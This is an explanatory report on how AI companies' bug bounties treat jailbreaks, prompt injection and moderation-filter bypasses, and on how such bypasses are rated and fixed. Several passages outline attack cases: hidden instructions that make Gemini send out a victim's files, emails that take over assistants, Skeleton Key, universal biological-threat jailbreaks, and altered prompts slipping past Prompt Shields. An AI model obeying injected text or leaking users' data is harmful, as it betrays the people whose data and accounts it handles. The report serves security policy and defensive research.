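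Microsoft's bounty normally excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and all content-related issues. Researchers can still report content issues through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". For a critical flaw, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 under inference manipulation and up to $12,000 under information disclosure, and a report that qualifies for both earns the higher award. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to investigate what data a bypass exposes.

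Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, in February and March 2026 for participants in a hacking event. That bounty also excluded agents that users had built insecurely. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is more explicit about partial attacks and doesn't reward a report that shows only that outside text can influence Copilot's output.

### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

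Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session when it first set out its reward rules for generative AI. In October 2025 it launched a separate reward programme for AI issues, which also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000.

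Google's exclusion of prompt injection does not rule out every report that involves it. A hidden instruction that makes Gemini send out a victim's files would still produce one of the results Google pays for. The rules are consistent if Google rewards reports of the theft and treats the injection as the method.

Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its AI bug bounties. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so eliminating them may be impossible. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged, however, that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking Google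 to include them.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) also gave a practical reason for reporting a bypass from inside the product. Such a report records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. The remedy is then long-term training of the whole model.

The difficulty of handling duplicate reports is a good reason not to pay the first reporter, but it doesn't change how dangerous a jailbreak is. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session fails for a website that screens public comments, as it did when Microsoft used it against Mindgard. In-product feedback works better for a person who has just seen a bad answer than for a business that has tested Model Armor on 1,000 texts and found a pattern in what it misses. The details of one conversation would add little to the business's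 report.

The business could try Google's programme for cloud products instead. Under Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a flaw is likely to qualify if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data, and Google judges the impact the researcher has demonstrated. A list of texts that Model Armor missed would not, by itself, demonstrate any effect on user data.

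### The rules at Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) started a disclosure programme on the bounty platform HackerOne in September 2024. A security researcher quoted by The Stack stressed that it was not a bug bounty. AWS asks anyone reporting a flaw to consider realistic attack scenarios and the security impact, so a report of text that Bedrock Guardrails missed would need to explain what an attacker could do with it. AWS also excludes "text injection issues", but this probably doesn't refer to prompt injection, because in web security the term usually means planting misleading words on a page.

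OpenAI (2026) introduced a public bounty for safety problems in March, alongside its existing one for security. The new program accepts attacks in which an outsider's text takes control of a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, as well as general bypasses of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. A systematic gap in a filter might qualify, but a researcher would have to submit it to find out.

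The 50% requirement makes reports easier to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts. But a less reliable attack can still be dangerous. If 1,000 employees' assistants read an email that takes control of an assistant 20% of the time, the attacker can expect about 200 successes.

For some severe harms, OpenAI runs separate campaigns that do reward jailbreaks. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), invited researchers looked for one universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

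Anthropic makes a similar division. As of May 2026, its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content but provides an email address for reporting them. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers and extracts detailed answers about biological threats. This comes closest to a bounty for bypassing a filter, although a bypass earns nothing unless the model also gives a substantially harmful answer. Researchers must apply, and those accepted can test the model and its current classifiers for free.

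These special programmes weaken the argument that a jailbreak matters little if it stays in the user's own session. Instructions for a biological weapon extracted in one person's session could still harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of such jailbreaks because the answers could be dangerous outside the chat.

### Whether a bypass is a vulnerability

Customers who want providers to treat a bypass as a vulnerability can argue that a filter bought as a security control fails at its job if anyone can make it miss a chosen text by altering a few characters. This was essentially Garraghan's reply to Microsoft. Piao and colleagues describe a related view, in which the way a system fails matters less than whether an attacker has broken a security property, such as the secrecy of a user's data. On this view, a provider that would fix a leak caused by SQL injection should also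 fix the same leak when a prompt injection causes it.

That argument works well for data theft, but a bypass alone may not violate any such property. Providers can also reply that a classifier is statistical and will always miss something. They don't promise it will catch everything, and they advise customers to use other safeguards with it. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's earlier explanation that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

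But an expected error rate doesn't excuse every kind of error. Suppose a filter catches 90% of abusive messages and the 10% it misses have nothing in common. An abuser who sends one message has a 10% chance of getting through. If a simple alteration makes the filter miss every abusive message, an abuser who knows it has a 100% chance, and the customer can't use the provider's 90% test result to estimate the risk from that person. A researcher can describe and reproduce that gap, and the provider can measure whether a change has closed it. The theoretical results suggest there will be other gaps, but software companies also fix security flaws one at a time without expecting to find them all.

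Providers argue more convincingly that severity depends on the application. A provider may not know what the assistant behind its filter can do. If it rated every bypass by the worst possible application, nearly all would be critical, and customers would soon ignore the ratings.

A provider could give conditional ratings instead. Microsoft already does this when it distinguishes between attacks that need a click and attacks that don't. A provider could rate a detector's weakness as low for an assistant with no private data and high for an agent that reads outside email and can send messages. Customers would still have to work out which description fits their system, but they would learn that the weakness exists.

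How a provider classifies a bypass also depends on the type of control. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks the user for permission before running a command, and Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to get around this step. The step has an exact rule, so any command that runs without permission is a fault. A moderation filter has no equally exact rule, because people can disagree about whether a particular joke is hateful.

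Piao and colleagues suggest another comparison, with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. On this view, the expectation that the supplier will prevent harm is new with AI. The comparison is reasonable for a general-purpose model but poor for a moderation filter, whose entire purpose is to detect abuse.

The case for calling a bypass a vulnerability is therefore strongest when a repeatable method defeats a product sold to stop attacks, even if the researcher hasn't stolen anything with it, and weakest when a single offensive sentence scores just below a threshold. Providers' rules rarely make this distinction. Most depend on whether the bypass harms another user, so they would put a complete failure of the filter and a borderline miss in the same class.

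### Attempts to rate jailbreaks

The lack of a common scale became more pressing in June 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US government used export controls to suspend access to the model after the discovery of a jailbreak involving cybersecurity. Willison blamed decision-makers without technical knowledge. Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts were requests for defensive work, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing software. If that is right, it is debatable whether the safeguards had failed at all.

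Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of jailbreak attempts. That rate depends on which attempts Anthropic tested.

Anthropic also published a draft scale with five levels. In its announcement, Anthropic said that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on an industry-wide version that would consider four things:

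- how much capability the attacker gains
- how broad that gain is
- how easily the attacker can turn it into a weapon
- how easily other people could discover the method

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities on which CoSnitch scored 8.8.

The first criterion resembles rules that providers already apply. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could find with a search engine, and Microsoft considers whether an answer contains information that isn't publicly available. The scale would suit hacking and weapons but not most of what a moderation filter is meant to block. Someone who gets a racial slur past a comment filter gains no capability, so the bypass would score close to zero, even though every visitor to the page could read the slur.

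### What it means to fix a hosted filter

A provider that acts on a reported bypass can add the missed texts to the training data and retrain the classifier. It can also lower the blocking threshold, put a fixed rule in front of the classifier, or train the underlying model to refuse the request. These changes happen on the provider's servers, so customers usually have nothing to install. They may also have no version number to distinguish the new filter from the old one.

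The change can also create new errors. Suppose a retrained filter catches most of the reported attacks, but its false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. A customer that sends a million harmless requests a day would have about 2,000 more of them blocked. Unless the provider announced the change, the customer would see the increase without knowing the reason.

Checking a fix takes more work than checking an ordinary software update. Brown and Jaycox note that a model may produce a reported response only about once in 100 attempts, and that an issue can disappear and return as training changes. If an attack used to work 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row before concluding with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen:

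0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Even then, the tester has checked only one wording. A provider could run such a test on many variants of the attack before and after the change and publish the results, but Microsoft published no such figures for the mitigations it made after Mindgard's reports. When Google addresses a content problem through long-term training, the fix may not arrive on a single date.

Customers tend to learn more about a flaw when they have to act on it themselves. In October 2025, AWS published *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a numbered bulletin on prompt injection problems in two coding tools. AWS marked it as requiring attention and described the conditions under which an attack could work. The affected software included plug-ins that customers install in their own programming tools. Providers sometimes issue notices for flaws they have already fixed on their servers, as Microsoft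 did for SearchLeak, but that flaw exposed private data.

When several companies' models share a weakness, a fix by one provider protects only its own customers. Microsoft faced this problem in 2024 with a jailbreak it named Skeleton Key, which worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing so that they could prepare their own defences, according to its *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. It also used Prompt Shields to block the attack on the models it manages on Azure, and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants.

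Microsoft's customers received these changes through its servers, but a company running a downloaded copy of Meta's model on its own computers would have had to add a filter itself. Microsoft gave no figures for how reliably Prompt Shields caught Skeleton Key or variations on it. In June of the same year, Mindgard reported that altered jailbreaks could get past Prompt Shields, so a detector that blocked the known form of an attack might still miss a disguised one.

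Confidentiality rules can limit this kind of sharing. Anthropic's security bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but participants in its safety bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy has a good reason, since a beginner could copy a published jailbreak for biological weapons. But a company with a similar classifier may learn of the weakness only if Anthropic passes it on.

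CNAS, a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity (CNAS, 2026). It also proposes monthly meetings between model providers and two government bodies, including the National Security Agency. These meetings would probably concentrate on weapons and hacking. A newspaper whose comment filter misses a new form of abuse would still have to hear about it from its supplier or find it on its own pages.
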